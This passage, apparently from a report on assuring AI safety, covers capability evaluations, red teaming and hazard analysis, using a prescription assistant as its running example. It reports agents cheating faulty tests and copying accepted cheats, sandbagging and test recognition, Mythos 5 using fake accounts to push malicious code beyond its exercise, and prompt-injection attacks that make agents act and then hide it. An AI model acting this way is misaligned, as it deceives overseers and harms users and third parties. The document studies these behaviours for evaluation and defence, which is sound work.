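None of this shows that drift is happening at any AI company. FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work should go. Without operational data, they could not confirm any pattern or say which matters most. They dropped two other patterns that didn't hold up, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic, which is some evidence that they didn't just list every concern they had. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it isn't suited to an agent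 that deliberately evades its monitors.

Combining several companies' documents into one imaginary developer may also make that developer look better organised than any real one. If Anthropic describes one safeguard and OpenAI another, the imaginary developer has both. This makes the absence of an owner a firmer finding, because none of the combined documents named one.

Developers could test for drift using data that only they have. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time between an alert and someone acting on it, the number and age of exceptions to the access rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. They also propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures could help an attacker. The prescription company could start by measuring the time between a doctor stopping a medicine and the pharmacist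 finding out.

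## Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do. The company that develops the model inside the prescription assistant can run these evaluations, even though it has no pharmacy where it could count late test results. Developers use many capability evaluations only to compare products. They use the ones that matter most for safety to determine whether a model could help cause a disaster and therefore needs stronger safeguards.

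### From a threat scenario to a score

Evaluators start with a threat scenario from the developer's threat modelling. In one of Meta's scenarios, which METR quotes in its survey of company policies, small groups with little skill become able to carry out complex biological laboratory work. Evaluators can't ask a volunteer to make a weapon, so they choose proxy tasks, which are safer but need similar abilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, these included trials of how much the model helped novices, attempts to automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. A set of questions is cheap and easy to repeat, but evaluators learn little from it about what someone could do at a laboratory bench. A trial with novices is closer to the scenario but costs far more.

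A model's first attempt often understates its ability, so evaluators try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. Without it, a test shows roughly what a careless attacker could get out of the model. Evaluators may give the model better tools, let it try several times, train it further on similar tasks or switch off its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Only seven of the twelve policies that METR surveyed include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities.

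Evaluators also have to choose how to score results. For misuse, the important quantity is "uplift", the difference the model makes to what people can do. If 5 of 50 novices complete a harmless stand-in procedure using a search engine and 15 of 50 complete it using the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The number of attempts also matters. A model that manages one step of an attack once in 1,000 tries would score close to zero, but someone who ran it 5,000 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

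### One threshold, from test to safeguard

A score leads to a decision only if someone has set a threshold beforehand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The harms it is meant to prevent include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses.

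OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of weapons capability. A model reaches the second tier when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year stops the baseline from rising whenever a company releases a more helpful model.

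Before release, OpenAI runs a set of proxy tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached the tier. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score isn't enough to confirm it, since a model can answer biology questions well and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI therefore also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as evaluations by outside organisations, and makes a "holistic judgment". It treats the result of any one elicitation round as a lower bound on what people might later get from the model. It has also sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not show that the model was below it.

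OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older document that the company uses alongside the newer one, sets out the safeguards. It describes the same level of ability in almost the same words and calls it "High". When a model reaches this level, OpenAI must have strong security controls around it and must add safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. These can include software that flags dangerous conversations and staff who investigate them. OpenAI's leaders decide what is needed, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. At the next level, "Critical", a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough.

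This process rightly counts doubt against the model. But the tier has no numerical threshold for "meaningful", so an outsider can't tell whether an uplift of 20 percentage points would qualify.

OpenAI's criteria also determine which harms get a threshold. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks an ability most closely only if it can measure the ability, the harm was not already possible with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Wrong renewals would not qualify, because clerks and doctors made the same mistake long before 2021.

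### The argument from inability

When a model stays below a threshold, its developer can argue as follows:

1. The model cannot do X.
2. The harm requires a model that can do X.
3. Therefore, the model will not cause that harm.

If both premises are true, the conclusion holds regardless of what the user wants, what the model's goals are, or how badly the safeguards work. A pharmacy that stocks no opioids can't have them stolen, whoever holds the keys. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its "models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that it would soon need reliable safeguards instead.

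Tests can support the claim that a model can't do X, but the claim that the harm requires X has to come from threat modelling. If there is an easier path that nobody foresaw, a model could stay below every threshold and still cause the harm.

The argument also applies only to harms that require a capability. The prescription assistant might endanger a patient by renewing a stopped medicine because it can't read a scanned letter. A low score in reading medical records is therefore a cause for concern, unlike a low score in weapons-related biology, which is reassuring.

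Once a model can do X, the developer can no longer cite the model's inability as a reason to expect no harm. The model may still never cause harm, just as most people who could poison a neighbour never do, but the developer needs a different reason to expect this, such as evidence that the safeguards work or that the model would refuse to take part.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for thinking that, as of July 2026, misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophic harm. It claims that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that they were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere, and that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

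Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this critical review but did neither, which is to its credit.

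If they are right, the case for safety in mid-2026 depended mostly on a premise that each new model makes weaker. There were already signs of this in June, when METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

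Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had also reached the top of most autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model could not automate AI research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come well before the danger. The threshold works only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

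### Rare failures

Tests of ordinary performance have a different limit, which is simply the number of trials. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Suppose the prescription company tests its assistant on 3,000 patient records and finds no wrong renewals. The true error rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million renewals would leave about 10,000 patients with the wrong medicine.

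| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 0.01 |

The last row corresponds to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, though the rates are not directly comparable because a renewal isn't a flight hour. Nobody could establish aviation's figure by test flights alone, since a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure. Aircraft engineers instead use fault trees and similar methods to combine test data on parts. Developers of language models can't easily do the same, so they depend more on the tests.

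The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. If the company's 3,000 records all came from clinics with tidy electronic notes, testing on them would reveal almost nothing about how the system handles scanned letters from a hospital.

With a list of hazards, a company can use the same number of tests to set a much lower upper bound on failures from each listed hazard. Suppose a hospital has recently stopped the medicine in one of every 1,000 renewal requests. A random sample of 3,000 records would contain about three such cases. If the company instead collected 3,000 of these cases and the assistant handled every one correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in such cases would be 0.1%. Wrong renewals from this cause would then occur in at most about one in a million requests. The company would still have learned nothing about failures from causes it had not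 listed.

### Ceiling and floor

An evaluator also has to decide how consistently a model must succeed before a task counts as within its ability. METR often reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mentions having estimated time horizons for many Claude models. The measure is useful for tracking progress and thinking about misuse, because an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. It is much less useful for deciding when to rely on a model, because a model with a ten-hour time horizon fails at half of all ten-hour tasks, and a patient whose prescription renewal is wrong can't choose the best of several attempts.

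Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference between what leading models can do and what they do every time. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models attempted every question six times. The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues calculated that, with four tries at each variant in a group, these five models would get all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time on average.

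If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher, so the errors must be concentrated in particular questions. This helps engineers, because recurring mistakes are easier to find than random ones.

These error rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. People working without tools on one question from each group were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try, so the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than these models. It does show that a model can score 97% and still regularly fail certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which should worry a company whose assistant reads scanned letters.

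### Agents that see each other's work

Most evaluations test a model by itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

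When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in each case.

An AI reviewer did not stop agents from cheating. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 went on to cheat. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

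A better test of a single agent would show some of this. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such message. The agents' beliefs about what was permitted seem to have mattered at least as much as the presence of other agents. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in other work.

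Something similar could happen to the prescription assistant. Suppose a pharmacy's software rejects any renewal that lacks the date of a blood test, and the assistant at one clinic gets past this by entering today's date. If assistants at other clinics can read its accepted renewals, they may start doing the same, even though each passed its own evaluation. Analysts using STPA would have reason to ask about the shared record, because it is feedback that influences a controller's next command.

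### Models that recognise tests

Evaluations are also less informative if models can tell they are being tested. During 2025, researchers found that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, and some models wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. How much this changes their behaviour was still in dispute in late 2026. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. After AISI's test of Mythos 5 went wrong, Anthropic and the institute compared it with newer models, which behaved better. The two organisations disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

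Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most in tests of tendencies, because it may behave better when it does. In a test of ability, recognition lowers the score only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, OpenAI planned to find ways of eliciting a model's true performance or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could do if it tried. The second option is safe, but it may mean putting strong safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

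Training can produce a similar problem even if the model never recognises a test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. The prescription company could reduce both problems by testing the assistant on live requests, where there is no artificial situation to recognise, and having a doctor check each decision before it reaches the pharmacist.

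### Conditions of use

Live requests would also include events that a prepared test leaves out. In the potassium example, if an evaluator tested the assistant on the patient's record from before the dangerous result arrived, the evaluator would mark "renew" as correct.

OpenAI accepts that evaluations before release are a poor way to deal with some risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that many of the risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations", for instance by monitoring after release. This is sensible because the effect of a propaganda campaign depends on how many accounts its organisers control and who reads the posts, and neither is a property of the model.

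METR was confident that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage partly because the public had also been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use comes too late to help with the decision to release a model, and it is less informative about work inside the company, where agents may have access that no customer has. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed misalignment risks from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This brings evaluation closer to hazard analysis because it studies a model in a particular workplace.

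### The case for capability evaluations

Capability evaluations are still a useful method. They are repeatable, so a developer can give the same tasks to each new model and see what has changed, whereas two teams analysing the hazards of the same design may produce different lists. Outsiders can also check them. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private so that developers could not train models on them.

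Tests of a model's abilities can also reveal dangerous tendencies that nobody thought to list. AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

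It did so to the detriment of other people, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. Anyone doing a hazard analysis of the test itself would have had to ask what a skilled hacker with an internet connection might reach. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

Evaluators now deliberately test for models' behavioural tendencies. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) considers whether AI agents would attempt harmful actions as well as what they are able to do. It plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed and by how deceptive it was. Such tests become more important as it gets harder to argue that a model is safe because it can't do harm, since a developer whose model can do harm needs evidence about whether it would. Models also have more opportunity to distort these tests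 than any others, by recognising that they are being tested.

Better evaluations can narrow some of the gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* and Vaid's experiments are both evaluations, so evaluators can clearly test consistency and mutual influence once they think of them. The developer of a general-purpose model has too many possible settings to try them all, but the prescription company has only one service to test. Its testers could add a blood result to a record halfway through a request, or show the assistant a shortcut that another clinic's assistant had used without consequences, and see whether it still refers the patient to a doctor.

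## Red teaming

Red teaming means having people or AI models try to make a system do harm, so that its makers can find weaknesses before anyone else does. A red team testing the prescription assistant might pose as a dealer who wants pills to resell, and see whether the assistant renews the prescription.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as attackers to test classified systems.

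Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and the practice spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, and a US presidential order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times.

People did not agree on what "red teaming" meant. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, mostly run by companies, and 104 research papers. It found no consensus on what to test, who should test it, what resources testers should have or what should happen to the results. Testers found problems in all six exercises, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. The developers may have fixed the problems instead, but they published so little about the fixes that Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell.

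### Four kinds of red teaming

The term still covers at least four activities, which differ in who decides what to attack and when to stop.

| Form | Who chooses the target | What counts as success | When the work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended work by experts | The experts, often with the developer | A weakness that the experts consider serious | When the time or budget runs out, sometimes after months |
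| Public competition | The organisers write the scenarios, and participants pick among them | An attack that meets the organisers' criteria | On the closing date |
| Automated attack by models | Engineers give the attacking model a goal | An output that a scoring program marks as harmful | When the computing budget runs out |
| Tests against a fixed list of harms | Whoever wrote the list | A response that breaks a written rule | When the testers have run every item |

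Experts do most of the work on Microsoft's red team. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. They advise starting with a possible real-world harm, working backwards to the ways someone could cause it, and considering where people will use the model.

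Microsoft's red team doesn't only play attackers. Its members have also posed as users in distress, and have asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss to see which genders it depicted. In one operation, the weakness was in an outdated video-processing component, not the model. These lessons and case studies come from Microsoft's own staff, so they are good evidence of what a red team can find, but not of how much it misses.

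Automation lets a team try far more attacks, but the program that scores the results has to be able to recognise harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can score simple cases such as hate speech but are less reliable in fields like medicine. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) warns that a high success rate can conceal a lack of variety. An attacking model can succeed a thousand times by exploiting the same weakness.

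Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from running a fixed list of tests, which they call benchmarking because it can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. In practice the two overlap, since testers often build fixed lists from attacks that worked in earlier red teaming.

### Between function and hazards

Red teaming has the same aim as designing against hazards, but its method is closer to testing function. Testers usually take a finished product, try a sample of attacks and report how many worked. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the main goal is to cover a system's whole "harm surface", but acknowledges that the field has no coherent theory. Without a list of the system's hazards, a red team can't tell how much of that surface it has covered. For the same reason, Mylius argues that developers need a systematic way to find hazards before they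 can be highly confident they haven't missed anything significant.

Majumdar and colleagues think that testing a finished product misses the original point of red teaming, which was to challenge a plan while people could still change it. They want the red team to start before anyone designs the system, by asking stakeholders what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do". This is nearly the same as the first step of STPA, in which analysts choose the losses to prevent. A red team that worked this way would do much of the work of a hazard analysis.

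### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The 464 participants tried to plant instructions in material that an AI agent would read during its work, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give no sign of it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, participants had to get an assistant checking for urgent emails to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

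Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed against some attacks, and the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the developers helped sponsor the competition, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

The organisers told participants exactly which action to aim for and showed them the conversation so far, which real attackers would rarely see. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. An attacker who could adapt to the agent's replies might do better.

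### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by a total, and the choice of total can change the rate a lot. Dziemian and colleagues divided by the number of attempts. Other researchers divide by the number of goals and count a goal as achieved if any one of many attempts worked.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a paper that compared two methods of attack. For each harmful request, the researchers judged one method on a single response and the other on the best of 392. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is:

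1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The paper reported success rates of 31% for the method with one response and 89% for the method with 392, and concluded that the second was more effective. The second may be better, but these figures can't establish that because the methods had different numbers of responses.

In Gray Swan's competition too, the success rate depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of attempts, but in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. The successes must therefore be concentrated in certain scenarios, although participants also spread their efforts unevenly. A company that wants to use the model has reason to check whether its own product resembles one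 of those 13 scenarios.

Mistakes in judging attacks can also distort the rate. Suppose a judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is *a*, the measured rate will on average be:

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

If 0.5% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and counts only 2% of failures as successes would report a success rate of 2.4%. About four in five of the reported successes would be mistakes. Dziemian and colleagues reduced this problem in 39 of their 41 scenarios by using ordinary software to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

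The requests may not be harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that another study had classed as political activity banned by OpenAI. They found that complying would clearly have broken the company's policy in only one case.

### From a successful attack to a harmed patient

To estimate harm, a company needs to know not only the attack success rate but also how many attacks to expect and how often its other safeguards will stop the ones that succeed. Suppose dealers make 1,000 attempts a year on the prescription assistant, 1% succeed, and pharmacists catch nine in ten of the resulting renewals. One bad renewal a year would get through. If attempts rose to 100,000 and both rates stayed the same, 100 would get through.

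A dispute in Utah was partly about those other safeguards. Mindgard, a red-teaming company, got a Doctronic chatbot to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Doctronic replied in MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text doesn't authorise a prescription, and that its system in the Utah pilot isn't allowed to renew controlled drugs or change a patient's treatment. Doctronic and the state also said that Mindgard had tested the company's public chatbot, not the system in the pilot, according to The Next Web (2026).

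If Doctronic's defence is right, Mindgard found a real fault but did not show that anyone in the pilot could get opioids. But that defence depends on restrictions outside the chatbot's conversation. Testing the conversation does not show that those restrictions work, so a red team should attack them too.

### When a red team finds nothing

Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the red team tried hard. Gray Swan held another competition in November 2026, with 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that about three-quarters of the participants never broke a model, while the rest broke models 157,308 times. Many of the unsuccessful participants may have tried only briefly, but a company that had hired one participant at random would probably have received a report of no failures.

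More attempts usually produce more successful attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attempts. With a single query, a selected set of attacks from that competition made models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

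The formula for the highest failure rate compatible with a run of clean trials doesn't help here, because red teamers' attempts aren't a random sample of what later attackers will try. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the more realistic goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. To help readers judge that cost, a red team's report should state how many hours the testers spent, what they knew and what access they had. For example, it could say "Two pharmacists and a security specialist found nothing in 200 hours" rather than just "we found nothing."

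### Cheating without an attacker

Some tests that come out of red teaming involve no attacker. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 to publish the results of 17 benchmarks. "Hazard" in the tracker's title means a harmful ability or behaviour, not a state of a system. One benchmark measures reward hacking, meaning how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

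Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The average share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Results also differed widely between models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. A developer's reputation is therefore a poor substitute for test results on the specific model a buyer is considering.

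These rates reflect ordinary use better than attack success rates do, because nobody is trying to make the agent misbehave. But they are still averages over scenarios that Gray Swan chose. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%, yet it would be a bad choice for a company whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private, but this makes it harder for buyers to compare the scenarios with their own work.

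### What red teams tend to miss

Most red teams look for weaknesses an adversary could exploit, but a lot of harm happens without an adversary. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot because of the risks of automatically renewing medicines that can have side effects or interact with other drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In roughly six or seven of every 100 cases, then, the system recommended a renewal that a physician would not have approved. The sample was small and many of these disagreements were probably minor,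 but they occurred without anyone tricking the system.

Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to find in a short test. Suppose the prescription assistant correctly refers 30 patients a day to doctors who have time for 28. After 60 working days, 120 patients are waiting, and a new referral takes more than four working days to reach a doctor. A referred patient who asks for a renewal three days before their tablets run out will now run out before a doctor sees the request. A red team that spent two weeks attacking a test copy of the assistant would find nothing wrong, because every referral is correct and the test copy isn't connected to any doctors. An analyst who asked how a referral could come too late would have a good chance of finding the problem.

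The fault here is in the organisation, which red teams seldom have permission to test and have limited influence over. Microsoft's red team identifies risks but leaves the remedies to product teams. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outside testers who would recommend it often lack the power to block it.

The brief also restricts what testers look for. In some exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, members of the public had only 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private information. If the prescription company asked its red team to look for dangerous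 medical advice, the testers might never check whether one patient could see another's record.

### What red teaming adds

Despite these gaps, red teaming can produce evidence that is very hard to dismiss. Suppose a tester poses as a patient who has lost her tablets, and the assistant renews a 90-day supply two weeks after the last refill. The test shows that this failure is possible, even if the developers dispute how often it would happen. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", which doesn't require measuring a success rate. It would also help someone warning of a hazard in a launch meeting without a benchmark score to cite.

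The company could then block early renewals in ordinary code. It would also need to have a person respond quickly to patients who say they have lost their tablets, because some of them will be telling the truth.

Red teams can also have knowledge that the designers lack. A pharmacist who has spent years dealing with forged prescriptions will think of lies that would not occur to a software engineer. In every exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is a strong point in its favour, but those methods were mostly benchmarks and automatic measures of offensive language, so the comparison doesn't show that red teaming would also beat a careful hazard analysis.

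A company that has done a hazard analysis can use a red team to check it. If the early renewal fits none of the hazards on the company's list, the list probably has a gap. If the testers find 20 separate faults and the analysts had already listed the hazards behind 15 of them, the analysis probably covers about three-quarters of the faults that these testers are good at finding. The company would still need another way to check for problems like the growing queue of referrals.

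## What hazard analysis misses

A company can also check its hazard analysis by asking a second team to analyse the same system without seeing the first team's list. The two lists often differ a great deal.

### Different teams, different lists

For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues held two workshops on the same day about a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA. The other used the structured what-if technique, a guided brainstorm with questions such as what would happen if staff did not obtain the patient list. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

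The FMEA group listed 72 risks and the what-if group listed 61. Only 16 of the 72 had a full match on the other list, and 14 had a partial match. The lists also differed on serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to investigate further, such as losing track of patients who miss appointments, and none of the 12 had a full match on the what-if group's list.

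The groups used different methods and had different amounts of time (six hours for FMEA and two for the what-if technique), so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from who was in each group. But teams using the same method disagree too. Two teams in one English hospital trust each did an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists.

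STPA still depends on analysts' judgements. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They say that such methods make these judgements easier to check but don't eliminate them. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) compared STPA with two other methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate validity and reliability, which was measured by how consistent analysts were when they repeated their own analyses.

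Other comparisons favour STPA, but less strongly than Leveson and Thomas do. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants were more effective with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA. However, they took 22 minutes longer on average with STPA than with FMEA, whereas Leveson and Thomas say STPA saves time. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (2023), McCormack, Read and colleagues compared four methods and found that STPA came closest to a benchmark analysis. Only one analyst used each method, so STPA's result may reflect the analyst's skill.

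*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares seven expert teams' analyses of the same ammonia storage plant. The teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. This is somewhat encouraging, though the comparison could not reveal an event that all seven had missed. Engineers have also known for a long time what can go wrong with an ammonia tank, and they have much less experience with AI agents.

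Combining several people's lists also helps. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' analyses with one by experts. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly better. Some risks the researchers had counted as false alarms turned out to be credible, which suggests the experts' list was incomplete too.

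### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how much is still missing. Suppose two teams analyse the prescription assistant separately. The first finds 40 dangerous scenarios, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has therefore found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the dangerous scenarios, then its 30 are 30% of the total, and the total is:

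40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 scenarios, which leaves 42 that neither has listed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

Potts and colleagues used a version of this formula to estimate that the warfarin service had 190 risks, of which their two groups had found about 110. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. They counted each partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches in full would lower the estimate to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 260.

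Two teams can also share blind spots, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the prescription assistant has another 50 dangerous scenarios that nobody on either team would think of. The lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 150. The estimate is also too low if some scenarios are obvious to everyone, because both teams will find them and the overlap will make the lists look more complete than they are. If the teams have very different expertise, the estimate can be too high, but that is safer than an estimate that is too low.

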